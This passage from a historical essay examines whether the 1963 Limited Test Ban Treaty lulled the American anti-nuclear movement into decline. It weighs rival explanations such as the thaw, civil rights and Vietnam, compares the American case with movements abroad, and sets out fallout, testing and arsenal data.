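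Opinion surveys also give this explanation little support. If the treaty had convinced the general public that the danger was passing, people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war should have dropped sharply. The surveys that Nehnevajsa collected show only a small fall between 1963 and 1964. Reassurance could still have mattered among the few people who were active in the movement, since even a large change in their views would barely show up in a national poll.

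The most interesting evidence about activists is *America and the New Era*, the manifesto Students for a Democratic Society wrote in the summer of 1963. Boyer thinks it shows remarkable confidence in officials. In his account, the young radicals trusted experts in Washington to understand how irrational a nuclear war would be and to find ways to avoid one. He says they wrote it soon after the test ban treaty was announced and cited the treaty in support. Some passages fit this reading. According to the manifesto, "a deep desire to avoid general nuclear war" was fundamental to the Kennedy administration's military policies, and the administration had "accepted a test ban" because it recognized that preventing nuclear war would take some agreement with the Soviet Union.

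However, the manifesto seems to predate the treaty. According to its full title, the organization prepared it at a convention on June 14-17, 1963. The text also refers to that spring's civil rights confrontation in Birmingham, Alabama, as about six weeks past, which again points to June. The negotiators in Moscow did not agree on the treaty until late July. The phrase about accepting a test ban therefore probably refers to Kennedy's declared willingness to negotiate one, perhaps in his speech at American University a few days before the convention. Unless someone revised the text later, the treaty cannot have caused the confidence that Boyer finds in the manifesto. At most, the manifesto shows that some activists were already inclined to trust the government on this one subject, and so might have been quick to accept the treaty as enough.

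Even that trust had limits. Students for a Democratic Society listed disarmament first among the three most pressing needs of the time and complained that general disarmament was not on the administration's agenda. It supported the effort to improve relations with the Soviet Union, but warned that American military intervention in poorer countries, such as Vietnam, brought "a continuing danger of escalation to full scale war." It even made its own version of the lulling claim, calling the administration's policies "aggressive tokenism" and arguing that reforms handed down from above to dampen conflict reduced the chances of real change. The people who wrote this were not obviously reassured, but they did think that officials wanted to avoid a nuclear war. That made it easier to turn to problems such as unemployment and racial inequality, where they expected much less of the government.

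### Fallout out of sight

Before 1963, the arms race regularly produced evidence that people could see or measure. Newspapers printed pictures of mushroom clouds from atmospheric tests, and laboratories measured strontium-90 from the debris in milk and children's teeth, where levels rose for years. After the peaks of 1963, the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis kept collecting teeth, but its results were now mostly good news, and missiles left no comparable trace in a family's food.

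Boyer calls this change a "loss of immediacy" and quotes several people who noticed it. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles ready to kill "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled," and that people therefore scarcely thought about them. In 1972 the physicist Kosta Tsipis said the danger was "not present to our daily experience." Weapons in silos and submarines gave television little to show. The mushroom cloud, once the standard image of the bomb, became a dated cliché in history textbooks. Boyer thinks fewer films, novels and news stories reduced public interest, which gave editors and producers less reason to return to the subject.

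According to Boyer, the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the increase, because a testing moratorium covered almost three years of the earlier period. Still, coverage fell while testing continued at least as fast as before.

In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students *Hiroshima/Nagasaki*, a documentary with graphic scenes of the victims' suffering. When they tested the students immediately afterwards, they found stronger resistance to the idea of nuclear war, even though the subject had almost disappeared from public life. Boyer doubts that such an effect lasts, and compares it to drivers who slow down for a few miles after passing a bad accident. Because the test came right after the film, it could not show whether any student later joined a group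 or wrote to a senator.

The treaty accounts for only part of the loss of immediacy that Boyer describes. Memories of Hiroshima were also fading, and the government was saying less about civil defense. Familiarity would have dulled people's fear even without the treaty. Bernard Baruch, who had presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions." Some visible tests also continued after the treaty, since France and China kept exploding weapons in the atmosphere for years. But their tests were fewer, and Americans who objected to them had no vote in either country.

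This explanation fits the opinion surveys better than reassurance does. People can stop thinking about a danger without deciding that it has become smaller. If the treaty mainly took the bomb out of the news, people should have thought about it less while their beliefs about war stayed roughly the same, as happened in the United States. But the same pattern would have appeared if other news had pushed the subject aside, and there was soon plenty of news about the Vietnam War.

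### Leaving the problem to the institutions

Meyer offers a more general theory, in which the attitude of experts and politicians matters as much as the public's. Some people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but they usually reach few others. In his account, a mass movement usually becomes possible when influential people disagree seriously about policy and the losing side no longer trusts the usual channels. That side then appeals to the public, since it benefits from bringing more people into the argument. Its criticism makes protest seem more reasonable to ordinary citizens, and churches, schools and politicians take up the subject in their own ways. The dispute between independent scientists and the Atomic Energy Commission over fallout fits this theory well.

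Movements decline through the reverse process. A government responds with talks, a treaty, a new agency or at least a change of tone. Officials listen again to the experts who had gone to the public, and marching begins to seem less urgent and less worth the time and effort. Meyer stresses that this can happen even if the government has not solved the problem, as long as political institutions "appear to demonstrate some elements of the capacity to manage" it. When a movement succeeds in getting a response, it therefore becomes harder to mobilize people further.

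Leaving the problem to negotiators was different from believing the risk had fallen, although people could easily do both. A person might think nuclear war as likely as ever and still conclude that negotiators were better placed than marchers to prevent it. That would explain how participation could fall while people still believed in the danger.

The effect of a partial agreement also differs from simple fatigue. In 1972 the political economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle," in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades largely on its own. Meyer objects that such accounts leave out how movements and governments respond to each other. If fatigue were the whole explanation, protest should fade after a few years whatever the government did, whereas Meyer's account implies that it should fade when the government seems to respond and revive when the response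 seems to fail.

According to Meyer, a range of political pressures had also led the US government to make the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency a separate body in 1961, before the treaty. This gave officials the full-time job of thinking about limits on nuclear weapons. Meyer considers the arrangement a gain because it kept arms control on the government's internal agenda after public interest had faded, and he cannot imagine disarmament without the negotiation and verification such officials do. Yet he also thinks that the permanent machinery of arms control "helped protect the arms race from political movements." Both could be true, since the agency may have kept officials working on arms control while giving people outside the government a reason to leave the work to them.

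The theory's main weakness is that it depends on people having believed that institutions were dealing with the problem, and that belief is hard to observe. If the only evidence for it is that they stopped protesting, the argument is circular. Interviews or surveys asking former members why they left would be a proper test, but Meyer's essay contains none for 1963. It covers several decades of protest and gives the test ban only a few sentences, one of which wrongly says that the treaty did not ban underwater tests. The essay gives a plausible account of a pattern that seems to recur, but that account needs support from the details of this case.

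### Whether officials meant to quiet protest

A stronger version of the lulling claim is that governments offered the treaty to make the protesters go away. Meyer comes close to this when he writes that political leaders have used arms control to manage domestic opposition as well as the arms race. His main evidence for this general claim is that agreements have often followed large protests, but we would also expect that if leaders had been persuaded, or had wanted an agreement for their own reasons.

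Some evidence from the 1950s suggests that officials worried about public feeling and hoped to steer it. Eisenhower's "cross of atoms" remark shows the worry, although by Wittner's account in Foreign Policy In Focus he was talking about "world opinion," meaning feeling abroad at least as much as protest at home. Boyer found another example in Eisenhower's papers, a December 1959 analysis of the film *On the Beach*, in which the last survivors of a nuclear war await death from radiation. The State Department and the US Information Agency warned in the analysis that the film's emotional appeal for banning nuclear weapons might lead audiences toward "radical solutions" and away from "practical safeguarded disarmament measures." So at least some officials preferred that the public support limited, negotiated steps. That does not show that they planned to use a treaty against a movement, and the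 analysis was written more than three years before the treaty, under a different president.

Boyer, Meyer and Wittner quote no document from 1963 in which an American, Soviet or British official gives the quieting of protest as a reason for accepting a partial ban. Such a document may exist in government archives. Its absence from these accounts would not prove much, since Meyer notes that officials rarely admit that protest influenced them, especially on national security, which makes their memoirs and interviews poor evidence. But the known reasons for dropping the comprehensive ban, above all the deadlock over inspections, are enough to explain the choice without a wish to quiet protest. The Kennedy administration also spent the late summer of 1963 campaigning for public support to help get the treaty through the Senate, so at that point, at least, it wanted Americans to take more interest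 in nuclear testing.

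## Other causes of the decline, and what the timing shows

Other things were already drawing Americans away from the test ban campaign when the treaty was signed. The superpowers had been on better terms since the Cuban missile crisis, some campaigners were worn out, and the civil rights movement was attracting many of the same students. Within two years the United States was fighting a large war in Vietnam. Any of these might have weakened the campaign even without the treaty. Testing the second premise of the lulling claim, that the treaty caused the decline, therefore requires comparing each explanation with the dates and with events in other countries.

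### The thaw and the tired activists

Wittner, in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, writes that the fading of protest after 1963 "to a large extent" reflected its success. The governments had signed a treaty, the superpowers seemed to be moving toward détente (a lasting relaxation of tension), and many activists felt they could return to their private concerns. In his talk in Peace Magazine, he adds that a decade of struggle had exhausted some activists, and that many, like the general public, took the treaty and détente together as proof that the era of nuclear crisis was over. He doesn't say which of the two convinced them.

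The thaw extended well beyond the treaty. When an 18-nation disarmament conference reopened in Geneva on January 21, 1964, President Johnson sent it a list of new proposals. The largest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1964), was a verified freeze on the numbers and types of long-range bombers and missiles. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints a clock that its editors set closer to midnight when they think the danger is greater. After the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, it stood at two minutes to midnight. TIME's *Magazines* reported that the editors later moved it back to twelve minutes to midnight and shrank it to an inconspicuous size on the cover. If specialists were that much less alarmed, it was reasonable for ordinary supporters to relax too.

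Opinion surveys offer some evidence that the thaw contributed to the decline independently of the treaty. Americans' expectations of a world war had already fallen steeply by April 1963, before the treaty existed. But Boyer notes that in earlier years public opposition to testing had diminished when international tension rose and surged when it eased, apparently because a calmer world made people more willing to ask for a test ban. By that pattern, the thaw alone should have helped the campaign in 1963.

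Exhaustion is a plausible explanation for SANE's founders and the older pacifists, but it fits the groups that collapsed fastest much less well. The Student Peace Union was only five years old when it disbanded in 1964. Because students graduate, it had always depended on recruiting new members, who had not yet had time to get tired. Its nearly empty last convention suggests it had stopped finding them. We would also expect exhaustion to weaken a movement gradually.

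### SANE's purge and the younger radicals

In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut charged that communists had infiltrated SANE. Norman Cousins was alarmed and privately told Dodd that the organization would remove anyone whose loyalty was in doubt. According to Boyer, the national board then barred communists from membership, revoked the charter of the Greater New York Committee and described SANE as a "deliberately autocratic organization." The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1961 that the national committee had replaced the old neighborhood groups in New York with new ones. Cousins told the paper that the ban covered anyone who was not free to criticize other countries by the standards they applied to the United States.

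Linus Pauling and the veteran pacifist A. J. Muste resigned as directors, and SANE's student branch broke away. SANE had never been close to students. One of its leaders later admitted that on arms control "we weren't looking for help from the youthful polloi."

If the purge had caused the decline, protest should have fallen in 1961 and 1962. It grew instead. Independent peace groups multiplied on campuses, and a San Francisco peace march drew 2,000 people in October 1960. Women Strike for Peace brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities. In February 1962 about 5,000 students went to Washington, where a small delegation discussed testing at the White House with McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. (One student proudly reported that a secretary had praised their well-groomed appearance.)

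SANE's membership is harder to trace. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, says the treaty "accelerated" a decline, which implies that members were already leaving. But *Die Anti-Atomwaffen-Proteste in der Bundesrepublik und in Großbritannien* (2003), a comparison of the West German and British movements, describes SANE's membership as fairly constant at about 25,000 from 1958. Neither gives yearly figures. Penn Libraries' list of SANE's papers includes a folder, dated 1963-1964, on a proposed merger with the United World Federalists. Organizations often consider merging when they are short of money or members, so the folder may suggest that SANE was in trouble before the Vietnam War escalated, though a title and a date are weak evidence.

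The purge probably did more damage after the treaty than before it. By 1962 thousands of active students had no ties to SANE, the main organization campaigning against nuclear weapons, and many disliked what they knew of it. SDS built itself partly as SANE's opposite, open to anyone and very loosely run. In Boyer's account, the treaty made the nuclear issue seem less urgent, but students kept their zeal and their taste for new tactics, which SDS was ready to use.

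Student activists took the civil rights movement as their model, because its sit-ins and marches seemed more exciting and more effective than lobbying. In 1963 and 1964, Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) used a grant from the United Auto Workers to send organizers into poor neighborhoods. The organizers found that residents were much more concerned about garbage collection than about the nuclear arms race.

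Competition from the civil rights movement could explain the American decline, and the timing fits. The confrontation in Birmingham took place in spring 1963 and the March on Washington that August, the month the three governments signed the treaty. In a letter to SDS members that December, Gitlin named both civil rights and the test ban as causes. But students had been joining civil rights sit-ins since early 1960, and the campus peace groups also grew over the next three years. Civil rights therefore seems more likely to have determined where students went when they left the peace movement than to have made them leave by itself.

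### Vietnam

The Vietnam War is the most familiar explanation for the decline, and a very good one for the second half of the 1960s. After the major escalation of February 1965, the war dominated the news and protest. The first teach-in against it took place at the University of Michigan that March. In November, SANE organized what its successor, Peace Action, calls the largest antiwar demonstration up to that time. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent the danger of nuclear war.

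In SANE's archives, Boyer found the agenda for a July 1966 board meeting. It was long and almost entirely about Vietnam and related matters, with "Disarmament-Nuclear Tests-Non-Proliferation" as item 9. The minutes record that the board discussed item 9 briefly and recognized that it needed continued attention, but noted that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended." Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather spend its time on disarmament and world peace, but asked, "is there any choice?"

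Nothing in these remarks suggests that the treaty had reassured SANE's leaders. They had put the Vietnam War, which was killing people every day, ahead of a nuclear war that might never happen. The physicist David Inglis, who had campaigned against the arms race for years, thought this was a tragic mistake because preoccupation with Vietnam hindered efforts to make a far worse war less likely.

The war also divided SANE. Benjamin Spock and some other leaders moved toward the most militant part of the antiwar movement, and the quarrel became public around a conference in Chicago in September 1967. Keys and Cousins resigned, and Spock left soon after. Keys concluded that the older peace organizations and the young radicals were "by their nature incompatible." Inglis became president of a short-lived splinter group that tried to do the nuclear work SANE had dropped.

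Paradowski suggests that SANE took up the Vietnam War partly because of its own troubles, as it was looking for another issue that would bring in members and money. His entry is short and its chronology is muddled in places. Peace Action describes SANE as an early critic of American involvement, so conviction surely mattered too. But an organization with a thriving nuclear campaign would have had less reason to look for a new issue.

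A few activists made the same move before 1965. At the University of Wisconsin, Students for Peace and Disarmament, founded in 1962 to oppose testing and the arms race, abruptly dropped the nuclear issue in the fall of 1963 to organize a rally about Vietnam. The student newspaper report that Boyer cites appeared on October 15, three weeks after the Senate approved the treaty. Vietnam could evidently attract peace activists that early. But American involvement there had already been growing during the year or more that these students opposed tests, and they switched only when atmospheric testing was no longer a pressing issue.

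### Deterrence and the peaceful atom

Other explanations concern the general public more than the activists. According to the theory of deterrence, nuclear weapons exist to stop the other side from using its own. Soviet leaders would not launch even a surprise attack, because they would know that the United States would have enough weapons left to destroy the Soviet Union. Once both countries could strike back, neither would gain much from building more weapons, and the arms race could in principle end in a tie. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained this publicly in 1967, calling it "assured destruction."

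Deterrence theory reassured people who accepted it. The political scientist Roy Licklider wrote in 1971 that it had removed much of the urgency from nuclear disarmament, at least in the short run. The theory also left the subject to a small group of experts at research institutes such as the RAND Corporation, who used game theory and computer simulations that most citizens could not follow. Hans Morgenthau, another political scientist, complained in the mid-1960s that the public could no longer meaningfully debate nuclear strategy.

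Civilian nuclear power gave people something more pleasant to associate with the atom. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and a "junkless society" that would reprocess its waste. In a 1967 speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?", he could answer no because he left out weapons. That year the strategist Albert Wohlstetter called hopes for civilian nuclear energy an "emotional counterweight" to thoughts of nuclear destruction.

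Boyer gives both of these as reasons for the apathy of the period, but neither fits a decline that began in 1963. The basic ideas were already in circulation before the protests began. The strategist Bernard Brodie had set out the essentials of deterrence in 1946, and President Eisenhower had launched Atoms for Peace in 1953. Most of the speeches and articles that Boyer quotes date from 1967 or after, too late to have started the decline. They show what officials and magazines told the public, but it is hard to know how many people they persuaded. At most, they probably helped keep Americans calm after the movement had already shrunk.

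### Numbing and the attention cycle

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought the underlying cause was "psychic numbing," a deadening of feeling that he had identified in interviews with survivors of Hiroshima and that had allowed them to carry on. In a 1964 article and a 1968 book, *Death in Life*, he applied the concept to people who merely lived under the threat of nuclear war. In his view, people normally bear the thought of death by expecting something to outlive them, such as their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war might destroy all of these, and people cannot face that, so they push the knowledge away and stop responding to it emotionally. This would explain how Americans could tell pollsters that they expected to die in a nuclear war and then go about their business.

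Boyer objects that numbing cannot explain why people's responses changed. A nuclear war could have wiped out everyone's descendants in 1962 as well as in 1964. If that prospect numbed people, it should have numbed them in both years, but the campaign was flourishing in 1962 and falling apart in 1964. He makes the same objection to the theory that the Pentagon and its contractors kept the public passive, since they had money at stake throughout the period, including when protest was strongest.

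A defender of Lifton could reply that numbing is a tendency that alarming news can overcome for a while, but that returns when the news stops. This seems reasonable, and Boyer holds a similar view, since he thinks the cultural climate sometimes counteracts the tendency and sometimes encourages it. But then numbing explains why people stopped paying attention so easily, and we still need the treaty, the thaw or some other event to explain when they stopped.

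Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle is meant to explain how public interest in an issue changes. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a growing realization of what real progress would cost, a gradual loss of interest, and a "post-problem" stage. Downs was writing about domestic issues, and the campaign against testing followed his order only loosely. Alarm began in 1954 and lasted about nine years. The euphoria came at the end, with the treaty, and the American decline that followed was sudden rather than gradual.

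*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* finds that organizational activity on an issue tends to peak either when public concern is greatest or immediately afterwards. This is a bigger problem for the lulling claim. If treaties follow the same pattern, governments will usually sign them just as public interest is about to fall anyway, and the treaty will seem to have caused a decline that it only preceded. The American record alone cannot rule this out.

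### The order of events

The main events, in order, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1963 | Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University |
| August 5, 1963 | The three governments sign the treaty |
| September 24, 1963 | The US Senate approves it |
| October 1963 | Wisconsin students drop the nuclear issue for Vietnam |
| December 1963 | Gitlin reports that peace demonstrations have virtually halted |
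| January 1964 | Rabinowitch describes a changed public mood |
| Spring 1964 | The Student Peace Union disbands |
| February 1965 | The United States escalates the war in Vietnam |
| July 1966 | Disarmament is item 9 on the SANE board's agenda |
| September 1967 | The quarrel over Vietnam splits SANE's leaders |
| 1969 | SANE drops "nuclear" from its name |

Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*, is the most useful witness to the change of mood because he wrote so early. He had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons since the 1940s, so he was probably quick to notice a loss of interest and may have exaggerated it. But Gitlin's letter and the end of the Student Peace Union also suggest that interest had fallen. All three date from at least nine months before the escalation of February 1965, and Rabinowitch wrote 13 months before it, so Vietnam cannot have started the American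 decline. The war very likely prolonged the decline, because SANE still had enough supporters in 1965 to fill a large demonstration, and without the war they might have helped to rebuild a nuclear campaign.

The effects of the treaty and the thaw are much harder to separate, because improved relations made the treaty possible and the treaty was then the best available proof of the improvement. Rabinowitch's account helps a little. He recalled that peace movements were still flourishing around the beginning of 1963. If so, the peaceful end of the missile crisis had not been enough to stop them. Also, if the superpowers had become friendlier but kept testing in the atmosphere, there would still have been strontium-90 in milk, and Women Strike for Peace would have kept one of its main themes.

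The campaign grew during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which complicates this argument. Falling debris from earlier tests kept the health issue alive, but campaigners also still had a permanent ban to win, because the halt was informal and the negotiations were in the news. After the governments signed a treaty and the Senate approved it in 1963, supporters had no obvious next vote to influence. This suggests that the formal settlement did more to end the American campaign than a pause in explosions alone could have.

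### The same treaty in other countries

The treaty and the thaw do not seem to have reduced protest everywhere. In West Germany, which was closer to any likely war than the United States was, attendance at the Easter marches doubled between 1963 and 1964. *Die Ostermarsch-Bewegung*, a German account of the marches, gives further increases to 130,000 in 1965 and 150,000 in 1967. From 1965 the marchers were also protesting against the Vietnam War and proposed laws giving the state emergency powers, so the later figures do not measure antinuclear feeling alone, but the doubling in 1964 came before that change.

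In 1963 the West German campaign's demands included no nuclear weapons on German soil, no joint production of them with France, and talks on a nuclear-free zone in central Europe. The treaty granted none of these, and the campaign kept growing. The American movement's central demand was an end to testing. The treaty delivered most of what the public understood by that, and the movement collapsed within months. This difference is the best evidence that the treaty itself mattered, since a general relaxation of tension should have affected both movements. It also counts against the idea that public interest was bound to fade at about that time.

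However, this comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways. The West German marches began only in 1960. Their founders felt let down when the Social Democratic Party and the trade unions abandoned an earlier campaign against nuclear arms, which may have made them slower to trust governments. The marches ended at Easter 1968, after a gunman badly wounded the student leader Rudi Dutschke. Protests against the Springer newspaper company, which radicals blamed for inciting the attack, largely replaced the marches.

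Britain also fits the lulling claim poorly because CND was losing momentum well before the treaty. *Die Anti-Atomwaffen-Proteste in der Bundesrepublik und in Großbritannien* attributes this to the campaign's growing radicalism. CND's call for Britain to leave NATO alienated many early supporters. The Committee of 100, a breakaway group around the philosopher Bertrand Russell, won headlines with sit-down protests but gave the whole campaign a reputation for troublemaking. The missile crisis did not reverse the decline. Cold War tensions then eased, and Harold Wilson, who was seen as a man of the left, became leader of the Labour Party, which CND had set out to convert. By August 1963 the campaign was already so weak that the treaty could do it little further harm.

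The treaty caused a new dispute among campaigners in Japan. *My Life* (Nishimoto 2013), an interview with the political scientist Makoto Kitanishi, describes the movement's world conference in Hiroshima on August 5, 1963, the day of the signing. Members from the country's main trade union federation wanted the movement to make praising the treaty one of its principles. Kitanishi was doubtful, because he saw some sense in China's complaint that the treaty gave three countries a monopoly on nuclear weapons. When the keynote speaker began a report that praised the treaty, large numbers of people started leaving because the union federation had decided to boycott the conference.

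The quarrel was older than the test ban, though. Shimotaka writes in *Nihon Hidankyo's path to Nobel Peace Prize, Part 3* that Socialists opposed tests by any nation, while Communists accepted Soviet tests as a defense against the United States. Supporters of two other parties had already left the movement in 1960 over Japan's security treaty with the United States. Even without the test ban, the movement would probably have split, though perhaps a little later.

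### How much the treaty explains

In the United States, the treaty was probably the largest single cause of the sudden fall between the autumn of 1963 and the spring of 1964. The timing fits closely, people who were there named it as a cause, and the contrast with West Germany supports this. The thaw and the civil rights movement also contributed, but the surviving figures are too poor to assign each a percentage. The treaty explains little of the decline in Britain, may explain the date of the split in Japan, and had no visible effect on the marches in West Germany.

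The treaty is a weaker explanation for how long the American decline lasted. If there had been no treaty but the war in Vietnam had gone the same way, SANE and the students would very likely still have turned to Vietnam in 1965 or soon afterwards, as SANE's minutes suggest. On that assumption, the movement lost less than a year and a half of strong campaigning because of the treaty, plus whatever a healthier organization could have kept going during the war. That wartime campaigning might have been worth something, since West Germany's Easter marches took up Vietnam in 1965 and continued to call for disarmament as well. If Wittner is right that many activists stopped campaigning because they had succeeded, part of the loss came from people who understood well what the treaty had done about fallout.

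## Whether the nuclear danger fell after 1963

The third premise of the lulling claim is that the danger that had worried many Americans was still there after the treaty, and may even have grown. "Danger" can mean the harm from peacetime testing, the size and quality of the arsenals, the likelihood of a war, or the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. These did not all move in the same direction, and the treaty dealt directly only with the harm from testing.

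### Fallout after the treaty

The amount of strontium-90 in the air fell very quickly. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, compiled the measurements in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000). The figures below are yearly averages in millibecquerels per cubic meter of air. One millibecquerel is one radioactive decay every thousand seconds. The northern hemisphere figures come from American cities and the southern hemisphere figures from Chile.

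| Year | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.72 | 0.074 |
| 1960 | 0.15 | 0.056 |
| 1963 | 2.17 | 0.16 |
| 1965 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 1967 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 1971 | 0.11 | 0.078 |

In the north, the level fell by about 97 percent between 1963 and 1967. The treaty was not the only cause. The United States had held its last major atmospheric tests in November 1962, and the Soviet Union ended its own series that December, so both had already paused atmospheric testing when the three governments signed. The 1963 peak came mostly from debris still descending from the stratosphere.

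The treaty made the pause in atmospheric testing last. Fallout had also dropped during the earlier moratorium, by about 80 percent between 1959 and 1960. But testing then resumed, and the explosions of 1961 and 1962 released 257 megatons, more than half the total for all atmospheric tests in history. After 1963 the three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again.

People's radiation dose fell more slowly than the radioactivity in the air, because the long-lived fission products strontium-90 and cesium-137 stayed in the soil. The total amount of strontium-90 on the ground kept rising until about 1967. Even so, UNSCEAR estimates that the world average dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, had fallen almost tenfold by 1979, and was below 0.006 in the 1990s. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year. By 2000, fallout made up 0.2 percent of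 the average background dose in Britain, according to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency.

UNSCEAR counts 63 French and Chinese explosions in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980, somewhat fewer than Burr and Montford's total, partly because it leaves out small safety tests. The 63 explosions released about 31 megatons, roughly an eighth as much as the tests of 1961 and 1962 alone. From 1968 China was the main source of new strontium-90 in the Northern Hemisphere, and for most of the following decade France was the main source in the Southern Hemisphere. The south, where just over a tenth of the world's people lived, therefore gained less from the treaty. Its strontium-90 levels had always been much lower than the north's, but in 1971 they were still about half their 1963 level.

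It is harder to say how much illness the treaty prevented, because nobody knows how many tests the governments would otherwise have held. A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Burr and Montford cite a federal study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. By UNSCEAR's figures, the tests of 1953 to 1962 released about 397 of the 440 megatons from all atmospheric tests. If deaths were proportional to explosive yield, another decade of testing on that scale would have caused

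11,000 × 397 / 440 ≈ 9,900

more American deaths. Counting only the part of the yield that came from fission, which produces most of the dangerous debris, gives about 9,600.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The location of a test mattered a great deal, and small explosions in Nevada gave Americans much larger doses than their yield would suggest. Another federal study, *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout*, added up the doses from five radioactive substances inside people's bodies and found a total of 66,000 person-sieverts. Under the common assumption that each sievert carries about a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer, this implies about 3,300 deaths. An estimate of thousands of deaths in the United States for each further decade of heavy testing seems reasonable, although figures as high as Keith Meyers's would raise it.

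National Cancer Institute scientists attributed 49,000 thyroid cancers to the Nevada tests. The treaty deserves little credit for preventing cancers like these, because 83 of the 86 atmospheric tests in Nevada took place before the moratorium began in 1958. It did prevent a return to that kind of testing.

A worldwide estimate of deaths would be even less certain. Much of the total dose comes from carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,730 years and will give people tiny doses for thousands of years. Any count of deaths depends on whether it includes those doses. Underground tests also occasionally released radioactive material into the air, and scientists in Nevada found that plutonium from one test had traveled 1.3 kilometers through groundwater in 30 years. But these releases were very small compared with the fallout of 1962.

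### How many tests followed

The moratorium distorts Boyer's comparison of the five years before and after 1963. The official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), allows a correction. The table excludes joint tests with Britain and the 43 American tests of 1963, the year of the treaty.

| Comparison | American tests before | American tests after |
|---|---|---|
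| Five calendar years | 183 (1958–62) | 229 (1964–68) |
| Five years with testing | 233 (1956–58 and 1961–62) | 229 (1964–68) |
| Ten calendar years | 268 (1953–62) | 389 (1964–73) |
| Yearly average over ten years, without the moratorium | about 38 | about 39 |

Excluding the moratorium, the rate of testing hardly changed after the treaty. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 77 tests of 1958 included a rush to finish before the moratorium and the 96 of 1962 followed its collapse. Boyer's figures suggest that the treaty increased testing, which the longer record doesn't support. But the record does support his more important point that the treaty didn't slow testing. Testing did slow later, to 103 tests between 1974 and 1978, but no agreement limited the number.

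Burr and Montford's judgment that the treaty made underground testing routine also needs some qualification. Before the moratorium, the United States had tested in separate series, but in September 1961 it began testing year-round in Nevada, and most of its tests there were underground from then on. The treaty confirmed this practice and ended American testing above ground.

The United States kept about a quarter of its underground tests secret at the time. *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, an official list from before the government disclosed the rest, includes 609 of these tests, while the full list has 815. In 1972 the United States held 27 tests and announced only 8. The secrecy made it even easier for people to forget that testing was continuing, although a complete list might not have attracted much attention by then.

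According to Boyer, some of the underground explosions were 50 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree until the mid-1970s to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, ten times the size of that bomb.

### The four safeguards

Vigorous underground testing was part of the political bargain that got the treaty through the Senate. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments," as Burr and Montford report. Their opposition would probably have sunk the treaty. That August they agreed to support it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

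1. The United States would carry out a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing program of underground tests.
2. It would maintain modern weapons laboratories and keep enough capable scientists in them.
3. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
4. It would improve its ability to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

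Kennedy assured the Senate that he would carry out the conditions. Better monitoring was also useful for arms control, because the main technical objection to a comprehensive ban had been that underground explosions were hard to detect. But the conditions on testing and laboratories committed the government to keep developing weapons.

Before the Senate voted, American officials publicly promised to use the treaty's permission to test underground. Boyer calls this permission a "gaping loophole," but the term fits the American case poorly because it suggests that governments exploited something the negotiators had overlooked or failed to close. A supporter who followed the hearings could have known that the treaty would not stop the development of new weapons, although the newspapers' talk of peace breaking out made this easy to miss.

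### Warheads and explosive yield

The arsenals are harder to summarize than the tests because there are several ways to measure them. The total number of warheads includes both strategic warheads, which long-range missiles and bombers carry to targets in the other country, and shorter-range weapons such as artillery shells and antiaircraft missiles. Total explosive yield is the combined power of all the weapons, measured in megatons.

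The table's American yield figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s. The American warhead totals are also official, though rounded from 1970 on. The Soviet Union published no such figures, so the Soviet column gives rounded estimates by Western researchers.

| Year | American warheads | American yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads |
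|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | about 1,600 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 15,977 | about 4,000 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | about 8,000 |
| 1970 | about 26,000 | 9,695 | about 12,000 |
| 1975 | about 27,500 | 7,368 | about 19,000 |
| 1980 | about 24,000 | 5,619 | about 30,000 |

By 1963 the American stockpile had more than doubled from its 1959 level of 12,298 warheads, and it grew only another 11 percent before peaking in 1967. Its total yield had peaked in 1960 and by 1980 was about a third of its 1963 level. By these two common measures, the American arsenal shrank during much of the period when critics said the arms race was getting worse. Defense Secretary McNamara spoke of the "mad momentum" of the arms race in 1967, and Boyer writes that it steadily accelerated. Their descriptions fit the Soviet buildup well, but not the American warhead count, which began to fall soon after McNamara's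 speech.

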